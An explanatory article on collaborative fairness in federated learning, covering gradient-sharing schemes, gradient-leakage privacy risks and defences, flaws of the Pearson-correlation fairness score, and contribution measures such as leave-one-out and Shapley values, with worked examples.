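# Collaborative fairness in privacy-preserving distributed deep learning: how contribution should translate into model accuracy

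## How do several parties train a model without pooling their data?

Federated learning lets several organisations or devices, called parties, train a machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. Each party sends model updates, usually to a central server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, for a method they had designed with mobile phones in mind. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, widened the definition to include groups of organisations, typically 2 to 100, whereas a phone network may have billions of devices. In the usual scheme, every party ends up with the same model. Collaborative fairness is the principle that a party that contributes more should receive a better model.

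### Training by gradient descent

A neural network is a large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters. One small network for reading handwritten digits, which Shokri and Shmatikov (2015), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, used in their experiments, has 105,506 of them. Training starts from random values. The computer runs a few examples through the network and measures the error E, the gap between the network's answers and the correct ones. It then works out how E would change if each parameter w changed slightly, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

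new w = old w − α × ∂E/∂w

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. One pass through all the examples is an epoch, and training usually takes many.

Strictly, the gradient is the list of slopes ∂E/∂w. Shokri and Shmatikov use the word more loosely for the parameter changes that a party computes from its data over a whole epoch, and much of the later work on collaboration does the same. These changes suit collaboration because each parameter is updated independently of the others, so a party can send some changes and withhold the rest, and a server can add up changes that different parties computed on different data.

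### The four arrangements

*Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four arrangements. In the standalone arrangement, each party trains on its own data and shares nothing. The weakness of this arrangement is overfitting. A single clinic's patients may be much alike, and a model that fits them closely can fail on other patients. The test accuracy a party reaches this way is its standalone accuracy, the natural baseline for judging whether collaboration helped.

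In centralised training, the parties send their data to one server, which trains a single model on all of it. This works well but exposes every record to whoever runs the server, and in medicine the law often forbids it.

In the distributed arrangement, each party keeps its own data and sends gradients to a server, which combines them and sends back an improved model. Federated learning usually works this way.

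In the decentralised arrangement, the parties exchange gradients among themselves without a server. Some schemes record who sent what to whom on a blockchain, a shared ledger that all parties can check. The parties then don't have to trust a single operator, and the work can continue if any one part fails. This arrangement is more complex because the parties need a procedure for agreeing on which updates to accept, as Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025) point out in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*.

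Lyu and colleagues compared standalone, centralised and distributed training on two standard image collections. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 50 parties holding 600 images each, standalone training reached 94.05% accuracy, centralised training 98.58% and distributed training 98.83%. On SVHN, a harder set of photographed house numbers, with 1,000 images per party, the figures were 81.60%, 95.44% and 96.19%. Parties that shared gradients therefore got models at least as accurate as pooling their data would have produced, and their gain over standalone training was larger on the harder set.

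### Federated averaging and selective sharing

The most common distributed method is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. One round runs as follows:

1. The server sends the current model to the parties, or to a random selection of them if there are very many.
2. Each party trains that model on its own data for one or more epochs.
3. Each party sends its altered model back.
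4. The server takes a weighted average, in which each party counts in proportion to its number of examples.

Federated averaging weights each party's model by that party's share of the training examples. If party k has n_k examples and returns the model w_k, and the K parties have n examples in total, the new model is (n₁/n)w₁ + (n₂/n)w₂ + … + (n_K/n)w_K. For example, three parties with 600, 1,200 and 4,200 examples have weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The largest party has the most influence on the new model, but all three receive identical copies of it in the next round.

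Averaging the parameters of two networks does not necessarily produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images. The averaged model performed badly when the two had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had a lower error on the full training set than either model alone. This is why every round begins with a common model.

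In Shokri and Shmatikov's slightly older method, selective sharing, a party downloads some or all of the latest parameters from the server and trains for one epoch on its own data. It subtracts the old parameters from the new ones to obtain its gradient, then uploads only a fixed fraction of the entries, starting with the largest. The server adds these to the global parameters. The method relies on the fact that only a few parameters change much in any one epoch.

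Parties need to share very little to benefit. Shokri and Shmatikov first tested the selection rule by itself on MNIST. Updating only the top 10% of parameters at each step gave 99.14% accuracy and updating the top 1% gave 98.71%, compared with 99.17% for ordinary training on the pooled data and 93.16% for a party training alone. On SVHN, updating only the top 1% reduced accuracy more, from 92.99% to 89.86%. They then ran the full method with 30, 90 and 150 parties, and found that sharing even 1% gave higher accuracy than training alone.

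Later schemes let each party choose its own sharing level, the largest fraction of its gradients that it agrees to release. Shokri and Shmatikov had already given each party full control over what it uploads, but their server answers any download request, regardless of what that party has uploaded.

### How parties differ

Parties rarely contribute the same thing. They differ in how much data they hold and in which classes the data cover. For example, one hospital may see a disease weekly that another has never recorded. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) calls these differences quantity skew and label skew, and adds feature skew, where the inputs themselves vary from party to party, as they would if two hospitals used different scanners. *Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, adds that parties can have different proportions of wrong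 labels. Parties with equally good data may also differ in how willing they are to share it.

Experimenters imitate these differences by dividing a benchmark unevenly. In *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, Lyu, Xu and Wang (2020) gave five parties 600 images of digits each, but the parties' images covered one, three, five, seven and all ten of the digits, respectively. In a separate test, they varied the number of images. In one test in the 2019 paper, Lyu and colleagues gave every party the same amount of data and drew the sharing levels at random between 0.1 and 0.5.

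Differences in the kind of data parties hold cause more trouble than differences in the amount. When the data follow different patterns, each party's local training pulls the model in a different direction. According to *Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, the shared model can then perform worse than the models parties train alone.

Much of the early work avoids this difficulty by assuming that the data are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each party's examples are like random draws from one common pool. The model's error on one party's examples is then, on average, its error on everyone's, so each party's training changes the model in roughly the same way. McMahan and colleagues note that distributed training algorithms typically make this assumption, and that phones violate it because the data on a phone reflect one user's habits.

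The IID assumption is also convenient, because an experimenter can satisfy it by shuffling a benchmark and dividing it among the parties. Shokri and Shmatikov did this when they gave each party a random 1% of the data, and Lyu and colleagues kept the same share per party in two of their three settings in 2019 so that they could compare results. The assumption also simplifies research on fairness. If all data come from one pool, a party with more data will usually have a better standalone model, so the parties can be ranked from weak to strong. Without the assumption, a single ranking may not be possible, since a small party may hold the only examples of a rare class. All three settings in the 2019 paper are IID, and Lyu and colleagues left measuring fairness on non-IID data to future work.

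### Why gradients need protection

Sharing gradients can expose a party's data even when the data stay local, because gradients are computed from the data and carry traces of them. In a simple text model that only counts words, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words a user typed. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that an attacker can also recover images almost pixel for pixel and sentences almost word for word. The attacker starts with a random input and a random label, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them step by step to bring that gradient closer to the one the victim sent. As the two gradients converge, the invented example turns into the real one. A server that collects gradients can do this to every party, and in a system without a server, any party can do it to its neighbours.

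It is still unclear how serious the threat is in practice. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that now work on larger batches of examples and on language models. But Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) found in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* that modern image models mostly resist attack, provided that the server follows the protocol and has no detailed prior knowledge of what the data look like. They studied only images, so their result doesn't show whether the same is true for tables of loans or patient records, which banks and hospitals often hold.

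Uncertainty about privacy can be enough to hinder a project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the model weights might expose patient information, and the project ended without an extension. The Swedish position has since become more favourable.

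Three tools recur in the literature:

- Differential privacy is a guarantee that an output hardly depends on any single record. A party obtains it by adding random noise, and a number ε measures its strength: if one record changes, the probability of any result changes by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.
- Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to add up encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A server can then combine gradients that it cannot read. The encrypted messages are longer than the originals, which raises the cost of communication.
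- Secure aggregation is a protocol that reveals to the server the sum of the parties' updates and no individual update, even if some parties drop out midway. It requires extra computation and extra messages.

Noise lowers accuracy. In Zhu and colleagues' test on small photographs, noise that lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 73.3% did not stop the attack, and noise that stopped it lowered accuracy to 45.3%. Setting more than a fifth of the gradient's entries to zero also stopped the attack, which suggests that selective sharing, where a party may withhold nine tenths or more of the entries, offers some protection. However, Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a server could infer private data from a small portion of a party's updates.

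### The large bank's problem

These tools protect a party's records but not its competitive position. The usual example, which Lyu and colleagues give in 2019 and again in the 2020 paper, is a group of banks that want to build a model to predict whether small and medium-sized businesses will repay their loans. The largest bank has the most data and very likely the best standalone model. If it joins, its data improve the shared model most, and every smaller rival receives that model too. The rivals' accuracy gain (final accuracy minus standalone accuracy) may be large while the largest bank's is small, and the rivals can use the improvement to compete for its customers. The largest bank may therefore hold back its best data or stay out.

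The example is hypothetical, and neither paper reports a bank that acted this way. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya expect the same reluctance from well-resourced hospitals whose partners bring poor or irrelevant data. In *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning*, Shi, Yu and Leung (2021) attribute this reluctance to the standard scheme, which gives every party the same model even though the quality of their updates differs. The scheme also allows free-riders, parties that benefit from the shared model but contribute little or nothing.

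The parties in this literature are mainly businesses and hospitals. Lyu and colleagues designed their schemes for financial and biomedical institutions, which are few in number and, as the 2019 paper stresses, legally accountable for what they do. The best-known systems in daily use, by contrast, run on phones and belong to technology companies. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of federated learning between organisations and found that adoption is still limited. The obstacles that came up included ensuring fair or equal contributions, privacy law, trust between the parties and the difficulty of persuading organisations to join.

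## What does fairness between unequal parties mean, and how is it scored?

In the standard example, the largest bank objects that its smaller rivals receive the same model as it does. In 2019, Lyu and colleagues turned this objection into a principle they called collaborative fairness, under which a party with a high contribution deserves a better-performing model than a party with a low one. They proposed to score it by the correlation between the parties' contributions and the accuracy of their final models.

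### The definition

The definition builds on an older idea, fairness through awareness, which holds that individuals who are similar by some measure suited to the task should receive similar outcomes. Lyu and colleagues treat the parties as the individuals and contribution as the measure. This determines how to treat equal contributors but not unequal ones, so they also require that the higher contributor receive more.

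A low-contribution party, in their sense, can follow the protocol honestly. It hopes to benefit from the others' data, but its own data add little or nothing to the others' models, or even make them worse.

Each party receives a model reward, meaning a better or worse model instead of money. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) points out that a trained model, unlike money, can be copied without limit. If three banks divide $90,000, a larger share for one leaves less for the others, but if they train a model together, all three could have the best version at almost no extra cost. Model rewards are morally contested because a scheme that gives some parties a worse model withholds accuracy it could have given them.

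The definition of collaborative fairness has kept much the same wording since 2019, but its scope has widened. *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift* (2025) still describes the aim as making each party's final performance reflect its actual contribution. The 2019 paper proposed the correlation specifically for IID data. In their 2020 paper, Lyu and colleagues dropped that restriction from the definition and also scored parties whose images covered different numbers of digits. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), a critical review, found the aim of matching performance to contribution in almost a third of the papers it covered.

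### Two other kinds of fairness

*Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) lists seven meanings of "fairness" in this field, including one about how long parties wait for their rewards. Two of the seven are easy to confuse with collaborative fairness.

Equal-performance fairness is the principle that the model should work about equally well for every party. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (2019) introduced q-FFL, a well-known method that gives a party more weight during training when the model makes larger errors on its data. Researchers usually measure this kind of fairness by the variance of accuracy across parties, where a lower variance means a fairer model.

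Fairness between demographic groups concerns the people a model is applied to, such as loan applicants, grouped by age, gender or race. One common measure, the statistical parity difference, is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Another, the equal opportunity difference, is the same gap measured only among people who merit a favourable decision, such as applicants who would repay.

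To see how the three principles differ, suppose a large bank contributes 9,000 loan records and a small bank contributes 1,000. The table gives three possible results. In each, the approval rates are the same at both banks.

| Large bank's accuracy | Small bank's accuracy | Approval of men who would repay | Approval of women who would repay | Principle satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 90% | 75% | Collaborative fairness |
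| 86% | 86% | 90% | 75% | Equal-performance fairness |
| 80% | 90% | 85% | 85% | Fairness between groups |

Each result satisfies one principle and violates the other two. A bank could therefore call its system fair under one principle while its customers reasonably call it unfair under another.

Collaborative and equal-performance fairness are also measured differently. Studies of equal performance typically test one shared model on each party's own data, so accuracies differ because the data differ. Studies of collaborative fairness give the parties different models and test them all on the same examples. When the data are IID, ordinary federated averaging comes close to equal-performance fairness, but Lyu and colleagues call this same arrangement unfair.

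The suitable principle depends partly on who the parties are. Xu and Lyu (2021), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, argue that equal rewards may be undesirable when parties are self-interested, such as researchers who have spent heavily on collecting clinical trial data. Rewarding contribution can also increase the advantage of parties that already have more and discourage weaker ones, so the method in *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning* (2023) favours high contributors during training but lets the others catch up eventually.

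### The formula and its two axes

The fairness score is the Pearson correlation coefficient, a standard measure of how closely two quantities follow a straight line. For n parties, where party i has contribution x_i and final accuracy y_i, it is:

r = Σ (x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / [(n − 1) s_x s_y]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages across the parties, and s_x and s_y are the standard deviations, which measure how widely the values spread. A party adds a positive amount to the sum if it is above average in both contribution and accuracy or below average in both, and a negative amount if it is above average in one and below in the other. Dividing by the standard deviations keeps the result between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means the parties lie exactly on a rising straight line, and a negative score means higher contributors tend to have worse models.

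Some papers report a Pearson correlation that differs from this score. Mukhtiar and colleagues describe its use to compare estimated contributions with true ones, which tests how well a scheme measures contribution rather than how it rewards it.

The vertical axis is always final accuracy. The horizontal axis depends on how the parties differ:

- If they hold different amounts of data, the 2019 paper uses standalone accuracy, which usually rises with the amount.
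- If they hold equal amounts but have different sharing levels, it adds two fractions: the party's share of the total of all sharing levels, and its share of the total of all standalone accuracies. The reasoning is that a party contributes more if it has better data and is also more willing to release what it learns from them.
- If both data size and sharing level are equal, the paper reports no score, because fairness is then less of a concern.

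*How to Democratise and Protect AI* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the same axes. Xu and Lyu use standalone accuracy throughout. It indicates the quality of a party's data, and because it does not depend on the scheme under test, they can compare scores across schemes.

### Why sharing level dominates the sum

In practice, almost all of the variation in the sum of the two fractions comes from the sharing levels, although the sum appears to weight data quality and willingness to share equally.

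Take four parties with sharing levels of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, values that Lyu and colleagues used in one of their tests. Suppose that the parties that share least have the best standalone models:

| Sharing level | Standalone accuracy | Share of sharing levels | Share of accuracies | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 0.100 | 0.256 | 0.356 |
| 0.2 | 91% | 0.200 | 0.253 | 0.453 |
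| 0.3 | 89% | 0.300 | 0.247 | 0.547 |
| 0.4 | 88% | 0.400 | 0.244 | 0.644 |

Contribution is highest for the party with the worst model and lowest for the party with the best. The accuracies in the table add up to 360, so each percentage point of accuracy adds 1/360 to a party's contribution, while each 0.1 step in sharing level adds 1/10. A party with a sharing level of 0.1 would need a standalone accuracy 36 points higher than that of a party with a level of 0.2 to have the same contribution.

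Gaps of that size do not occur in these experiments when parties hold equal amounts of similar data. When Xu and Lyu divided digit images evenly among ten parties, the average and best standalone accuracies both rounded to 91%. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, the average was 46% and the best was 47%.

The imbalance depends on how widely the values spread relative to their average, not on the number of parties, because each fraction equals the party's value divided by n times the average value. If all sharing levels between 0.1 and 0.5, the range in the 2019 experiments, are equally likely, their standard deviation is about 38% of their average. For standalone accuracies with an average of 90% and a standard deviation of one percentage point, the ratio is about 1%.

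When sharing levels differ, the score depends almost entirely on whether parties that agree to release more end up with better models, so it is a very poor measure of whether the scheme rewards good data.

### Why a correlation and not a ranking

The definition only requires that higher contributors receive better models, and a ranking would be enough to check that. Xu and Lyu wanted a measure that also reflects the size of the differences. In their example, three parties have contributions of 1, 2 and 10. Rewards of 2, 3 and 4 and rewards of 2, 4 and 20 both put the parties in the right order, so a comparison of ranks would give both sets a perfect score. The second set matches the contributions much better, because the last party contributes far more than the others. The Pearson correlation is 0.9122 for the first set and 1 for the second.

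This is an advantage over ranking, but a smaller one than the example suggests. A score of 1 means that rewards rise in a straight line with contributions, which does not make them proportional. For contributions of 1, 2 and 10, rewards of 2, 4 and 20 are proportional and score exactly 1. Rewards of 21, 22 and 30 also score exactly 1, although the last party contributes ten times as much as the first and receives less than one and a half times as much.

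The score is undefined if all contributions are identical, because s_x is then zero and the formula divides by it. Xu and Lyu reward all parties equally in this case, which is sensible, but measured accuracies almost never tie exactly. For the ten parties with equal data, the average and best standalone accuracies both rounded to 91%. The 2019 paper gave no score in this setting, but Xu and Lyu report 83 out of 100 for their own scheme and −31 for federated averaging. These scores depend on which party happened to get slightly better images.

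The score is also undefined when all parties end with the same model, because s_y is then zero. The standard scheme that collaborative fairness was meant to correct therefore has no score. When Lyu and colleagues tested the standard methods in 2020, they worked around this by having the parties take turns. Each party downloads parameters, trains and uploads its changes before the next one starts, which leaves the parties with slightly different models. Lyu and colleagues describe the resulting differences in performance as insignificant, but the formula magnifies them. With ten parties training on digits, selective sharing scored −78 out of 100 when parties uploaded a tenth of their gradients and 91 when they uploaded all of them.

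### Four outcomes with the same score

The more basic limitation is that the score stays the same when everyone's accuracy rises by the same number of points, or when all the gaps between parties are multiplied by the same positive factor. Suppose every party's final accuracy is a straight-line function of its contribution, y = a + bx, with b greater than zero. Each party's distance from the average final accuracy is then b times its distance from the average contribution, and s_y is b times s_x. The b cancels out of the formula and a does not appear in it, so the score is 1 whatever their values.

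The table shows four possible outcomes of a collaboration between three parties with standalone accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, which also serve as their contributions. The last column correlates contribution with accuracy gain instead of final accuracy.

| Outcome | Final accuracies | Fairness score | Accuracy gains | Correlation of contribution with gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gains | 60, 70, 80 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | Undefined |
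| All gain equally | 70, 80, 90 | 1 | 10, 10, 10 | Undefined |
| The weakest gains most | 80, 85, 90 | 1 | 20, 15, 10 | −1 |
| The strongest gains most | 60, 75, 90 | 1 | 0, 5, 10 | 1 |

For the outcome 80, 85, 90, the contributions differ from their average by −10, 0 and 10, and the final accuracies differ from theirs by −5, 0 and 5. The products of these differences add up to 100, which is the numerator. The denominator is n − 1 times the two standard deviations, or 2 × 10 × 5 = 100. For the outcome 60, 75, 90, the numerator and denominator are both 300, so the result is 1 in both cases.

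The parties would see these outcomes very differently. If nobody gains, the collaboration was a waste of effort. If the final accuracies are 60, 75 and 90, the weakest party has spent time and exposed its gradients for nothing. If they are 80, 85 and 90, the strongest party has helped its nearest rival halve the gap between them. A measure of equal performance would at least distinguish some of these outcomes, since the variance of final accuracy is lowest for 80, 85, 90 and highest for 60, 75, 90.

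A collaboration can get a perfect score even if it harms every party. Final accuracies of 50, 60 and 70 also give exactly 1, although every party would have done better alone. This violates individual rationality, the condition that no party ends up worse off than if it had trained by itself. Researchers have to compare final with standalone accuracy separately to rule this out, as Lyu and colleagues do in both papers.

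Free-riders can also do well under a perfect score. Lyu and colleagues give an extreme case of unfairness in *How to Democratise and Protect AI*: one party has a 90% model, one has an 80% model and one is a free-rider with no data, but all three receive the same model in the standard scheme. Suppose the task is to recognise ten digits and the free-rider's standalone accuracy is 10%, from guessing. A scheme that gives the parties final accuracies of 94%, 93% and 86% respectively scores exactly 1, even though the free-rider gains 76 percentage points and the best contributor gains 4.

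Some researchers avoid this by defining fairness as a set of conditions rather than a correlation. For instance, *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (2020) requires that two parties whose data are equally useful to every possible group receive equally valuable models, and *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) requires that a party that adds nothing of value receive no reward.

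### Final accuracy or accuracy gain?

The four outcomes have the same score because final accuracy includes each party's standalone accuracy, which it had before joining. If a party with a standalone accuracy of 80% ends with 90%, the collaboration accounts for ten points, but all 90 count as its reward in the fairness score. Standalone accuracy is therefore on both axes, both as the party's contribution and as the largest part of its reward. This alone pushes the correlation upwards, and if the collaboration changes nothing, the correlation is perfect.

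Correlating contribution with accuracy gain removes this overlap. On a straight line y = a + bx, the gain y − x is a + (b − 1)x. It rises with contribution only if b is greater than 1, meaning the collaboration has widened the gaps between the parties. If b is less than 1, the gaps have narrowed and the correlation is −1. If b is exactly 1, all gains are equal and the correlation is undefined, whether the collaboration helps everyone equally or helps nobody.

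The standard scheme can also be scored by gain. If the three parties all receive the same 95% model, they gain 35, 25 and 15 points, and the correlation with contribution is −1. The more a party contributes, the less it gains, which is the largest bank's complaint. The correlation would be −1 for any shared model, however accurate, because each party's gain is the shared accuracy minus its own standalone accuracy.

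In *CYCle*, Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar (2025) move the definition in this direction. They write that the correlation between parties' accuracy without collaboration and their accuracy with it has drawbacks as a measure of fairness. They ask instead that no party be harmed and that gains reflect contributions. Nandakumar also co-wrote the 2019 paper that introduced the correlation.

### Three principles

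The word "reward" therefore covers at least three principles that people could reasonably call fair:

- **A better model for more contribution.** Final accuracies should be in the same order as contributions. All four outcomes in the table satisfy this principle, including the one in which nobody gains.
- **Equal gain.** Every party should benefit by the same amount. Final accuracies of 70, 80 and 90 satisfy this, and the stronger parties keep exactly the lead they had.
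- **Gain in proportion to contribution.** A party that contributes twice as much should benefit twice as much.

Lyu and colleagues' definition states only the first principle. They also write of performance "commensurate" with contribution, which suggests something closer to proportion, but a high fairness score can't establish that. A bank that joined on that promise might expect to gain more than its rivals but gain less, even though the scheme scored 1.

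Proportional gain is also stricter than a correlation of 1 between contribution and gain. In the outcome 60, 75, 90, the gains rise linearly with contribution, so the correlation is 1, but the weakest party gains nothing despite contributing three quarters as much as the strongest. Proportional gains would be in the ratio 6 : 7 : 8, as in final accuracies of 66, 77 and 88. This ratio depends on which accuracy counts as zero contribution. In a task with ten equally common classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy, so one could argue that the parties contribute 50, 60 and 70 points and that their gains should be in the ratio 5 : 6 : 7.

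Equal gain has a similar difficulty because it depends on the unit. If a weaker party's accuracy rises from 60% to 70% and a stronger party's rises from 80% to 90%, both gain ten points. The weaker party gains more relative to its starting accuracy (17% against 12.5%), but the stronger party eliminates a larger share of its errors (half against a quarter). *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* addresses a related choice in how to measure contribution, and measures what a party adds to a group as a ratio instead of a difference.

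Proportionality can also apply to final results instead of gains. *Models of fairness in federated learning* (2021) calls errors proportional if a party with c times as many examples has 1/c times as much error. For example, if a party with 1,000 examples has an error of 20%, a party with 4,000 should have 5%. In the paper's mathematical model, parties that train alone have proportional errors. When parties collaborate and each receives a model tailored to it, small parties have less error than proportionality would give them. They still tend to have more error than large parties, but the gap is narrower than if everyone had trained alone.

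## How is a party's contribution measured?

The fairness score and any scheme that decides which model each party receives both require a number for each party's contribution. Researchers compute this number in several ways. Counting a party's data takes the least computation, and testing what the party adds to every possible group of the others takes the most.

To compare the methods, suppose three clinics, A, B and C, want to train a model together. A and C hold the same 3,000 records. B holds 1,000 records of conditions that the other two rarely see. The value of a group is the accuracy its data can produce, in percentage points above guessing, so a group with no data has a value of 0. A and C each reach 60 alone and 60 together, because the second copy adds nothing. B reaches 38 alone and 80 with A, C or both.

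### Measures that look at one party at a time

The simplest measure is the number of examples a party declares. Federated averaging weights the parties' models by this number, so using it takes no extra work. However, the server has to trust the declared number, and a party that copies every record doubles its apparent contribution. The number of examples is also a poor measure of their quality. By this measure, A and C each contribute three times as much as B, but the group would lose nothing if one of them left and would lose 20 points without B.

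Standalone accuracy takes quality into account. It requires a test set that all parties accept and one training run per party. But it ignores overlap, so A and C both score 60 even though one of them is redundant. It can also badly underrate a party with a rare class. A party that has only images of the digit 9 gets 10% on a test with equal numbers of all ten digits, no better than guessing. Yet if nobody else has any 9s, the others can't exceed 90% without that party.

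*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* reports an experiment that illustrates the overlap problem. The largest of three parties had 400 synthetic records, the second had 300 of its own, and the third had 250 copied from the largest party's set. The researchers valued the data using a measure that reflects the probability the trained model assigns to a set of validation data. On their own, the copied records were worth slightly more than the second party's original records, at 0.1346 against 0.1306. Combined with the largest party's data, the copied records gave a lower value than the original ones, at 0.1469 against 0.1647.

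In federated learning, a server can also test each party's update by applying it to the current shared model and measuring the change in accuracy on a validation set (labelled examples that nobody trains on). This takes one test per party per round and no extra training, but the server must have a suitable validation set and see individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. The measure still does not account for overlap, and its treatment of rare classes depends on the validation set. If a disease appears in 1% of the validation records, a party that supplies every known case can add at most one percentage point of accuracy by enabling the model to recognise it.

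Some servers compare the updates with each other instead of using a validation set. This is even riskier for a party with rare data, because its updates look like outliers. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rewarding the Heroes*, using handwriting samples from 500 writers. They designated some parties as holders of unusually valuable data and calculated how often each method ranked such a party above an ordinary one. Krum, a rule that protects against malicious updates by favouring those close to the others, ranked the valuable party higher only 32% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

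### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Leave-one-out measures what the group would lose if a party left, which is the value of all parties together minus the value of all the others. It requires the value of the full group and of the n groups with one party missing. A party with rare data gets credit for it, so B gets 80 − 60 = 20. But A and C both get 0 because their data duplicate each other, even though the group's value would fall from 80 to 38 if both left.

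The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, solves this by considering all the orders in which the parties could join. In each order, a party's marginal contribution is the amount by which the value rises when it joins those already there. The Shapley value is the average of these amounts:

φ_i = (1/n!) Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

The sum covers all n! orders, P is the set of parties that join before party i, and v is the value of a group.

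With two parties there are only two orders. Suppose the first party has a value of 40 alone, the second has 50, and together they reach 55:

| Order of joining | First party adds | Second party adds |
|---|---|---|
| First party, then second | 40 | 15 |
| Second party, then first | 5 | 50 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 22.5 | 32.5 |

The two Shapley values add up to 55, the full value of the collaboration. Leave-one-out would give the parties 5 and 15, leaving 35 points unassigned. Those 35 points come from the overlap between the two datasets, and the Shapley value divides them equally.

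The three clinics can join in six possible orders. A adds 60 in the two orders where it comes first, 42 in the one where it joins B alone, and nothing in the other three, where C is already there. A and C therefore each have a Shapley value of 162/6 = 27. B adds 38 in the two orders where it comes first and 20 in the other four, so its value is 156/6 = 26. The copies now share the credit for their data, but B still ranks slightly below each of them.

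The Shapley value takes a lot of computation because it depends on the value of every possible group. Ten parties form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and 16 parties form 65,536. Training a separate model for each is rarely practical. A server can avoid this training by reusing the updates it already has. In every round, it combines each group's updates into a trial model, tests that model, and calculates Shapley values from the results. It then adds up each party's values over all rounds. GTG-Shapley, a widely used approximation, also skips rounds in which the shared model barely improved, samples only some of the orders in which parties can join, and stops evaluating an order when further parties add little.

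Faster ways of measuring contribution can be less accurate. In a test with 16 parties on small colour photographs, Cheng and colleagues needed 18,500 seconds, about five hours, to compute the exact values. GTG-Shapley took 12.4 seconds, and its ranking of the parties had a correlation of 0.81 with the exact ranking. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the parties' updates, took about half a second, but its correlation was only 0.355. Cheng and colleagues' own method groups parties with similar updates, values the groups, and then divides each group's value among its members. It was as fast as cosine similarity and had a correlation of 0.985.

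### The fairness conditions

The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. The parties' values add up to the value of the full group (efficiency). Interchangeable parties get equal values (symmetry). A party that adds nothing to any group gets nothing (the null player condition). And if every group's value is the sum of two quantities, each party's value is the sum of what it would get from each quantity alone (additivity).

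Efficiency makes sense for money but less so for models, which can be copied. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a different set of four conditions:

- **Uselessness:** a party that adds no value to any group gets no reward.
- **Symmetry:** two parties that add the same value to every group get equal rewards.
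- **Monotonicity:** if a party's marginal contribution to every group is at least as large in one situation as in another, its reward is at least as large too.
- **Strict monotonicity:** if, in addition, its marginal contribution to at least one group is larger, its reward must be larger.

The last two conditions compare the same party in two situations. Suppose clinic C replaces its copied records with new ones that also give it a standalone accuracy of 60. It is now more useful to A and no less useful to anyone else, so its reward should rise. A scheme that rewards standalone accuracy would leave the reward unchanged, which violates strict monotonicity.

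Standalone value, leave-one-out and the Shapley value are all semivalues, which are weighted averages of a party's marginal contributions to groups of other parties. They differ only in how they weight the groups. Standalone value counts only what a party adds to an empty group, leave-one-out counts only what it adds to all the others together, and the Shapley value gives every group size the same total weight. Every semivalue satisfies the first three conditions, but strict monotonicity also requires some weight on every group size, so only the Shapley value satisfies it among these three.

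### Ratios instead of differences

*A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, from October 2025, keeps the average over all orders but measures each marginal contribution as a relative improvement:

v(P ∪ {i}) / v(P) − 1

A party's gain is divided by the group's value before the party joined. A party that raises a group's value from 40 to 60 gets 0.5, and one that raises it from 80 to 100 gets 0.25, although both add 20 points. If the group had no value before the party joined, the ratio is undefined and the party gets 0 for that joining order. A party therefore gets no direct credit for what it can do alone.

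This change reverses the ranking of the three clinics. A gets credit in only one of the six orders, when it joins B and raises the value from 38 to 80. That is an improvement of 1.105, or 0.18 when averaged over six orders. C also gets 0.18. B raises the value from 60 to 80 in four orders, an improvement of one third each time, which averages 0.22. The table shows how the clinics fare under each measure:

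| Measure | A | B | C | Groups to evaluate for n parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared size | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | None |
| Standalone value | 60 | 38 | 60 | n |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 20 | 0 | n + 1 |
| Shapley value | 27 | 26 | 27 | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Ratio-based Shapley value | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 2ⁿ − 1 |

The fairness conditions don't determine whether A or B should rank higher, because A adds more to an empty group and B adds more to C. The ratio paper generalizes this point by proving that the ratio-based value satisfies slightly weakened versions of the fairness conditions that earlier work set for model rewards, so these conditions do not single out one measure. The paper leaves open which other measures would also qualify.

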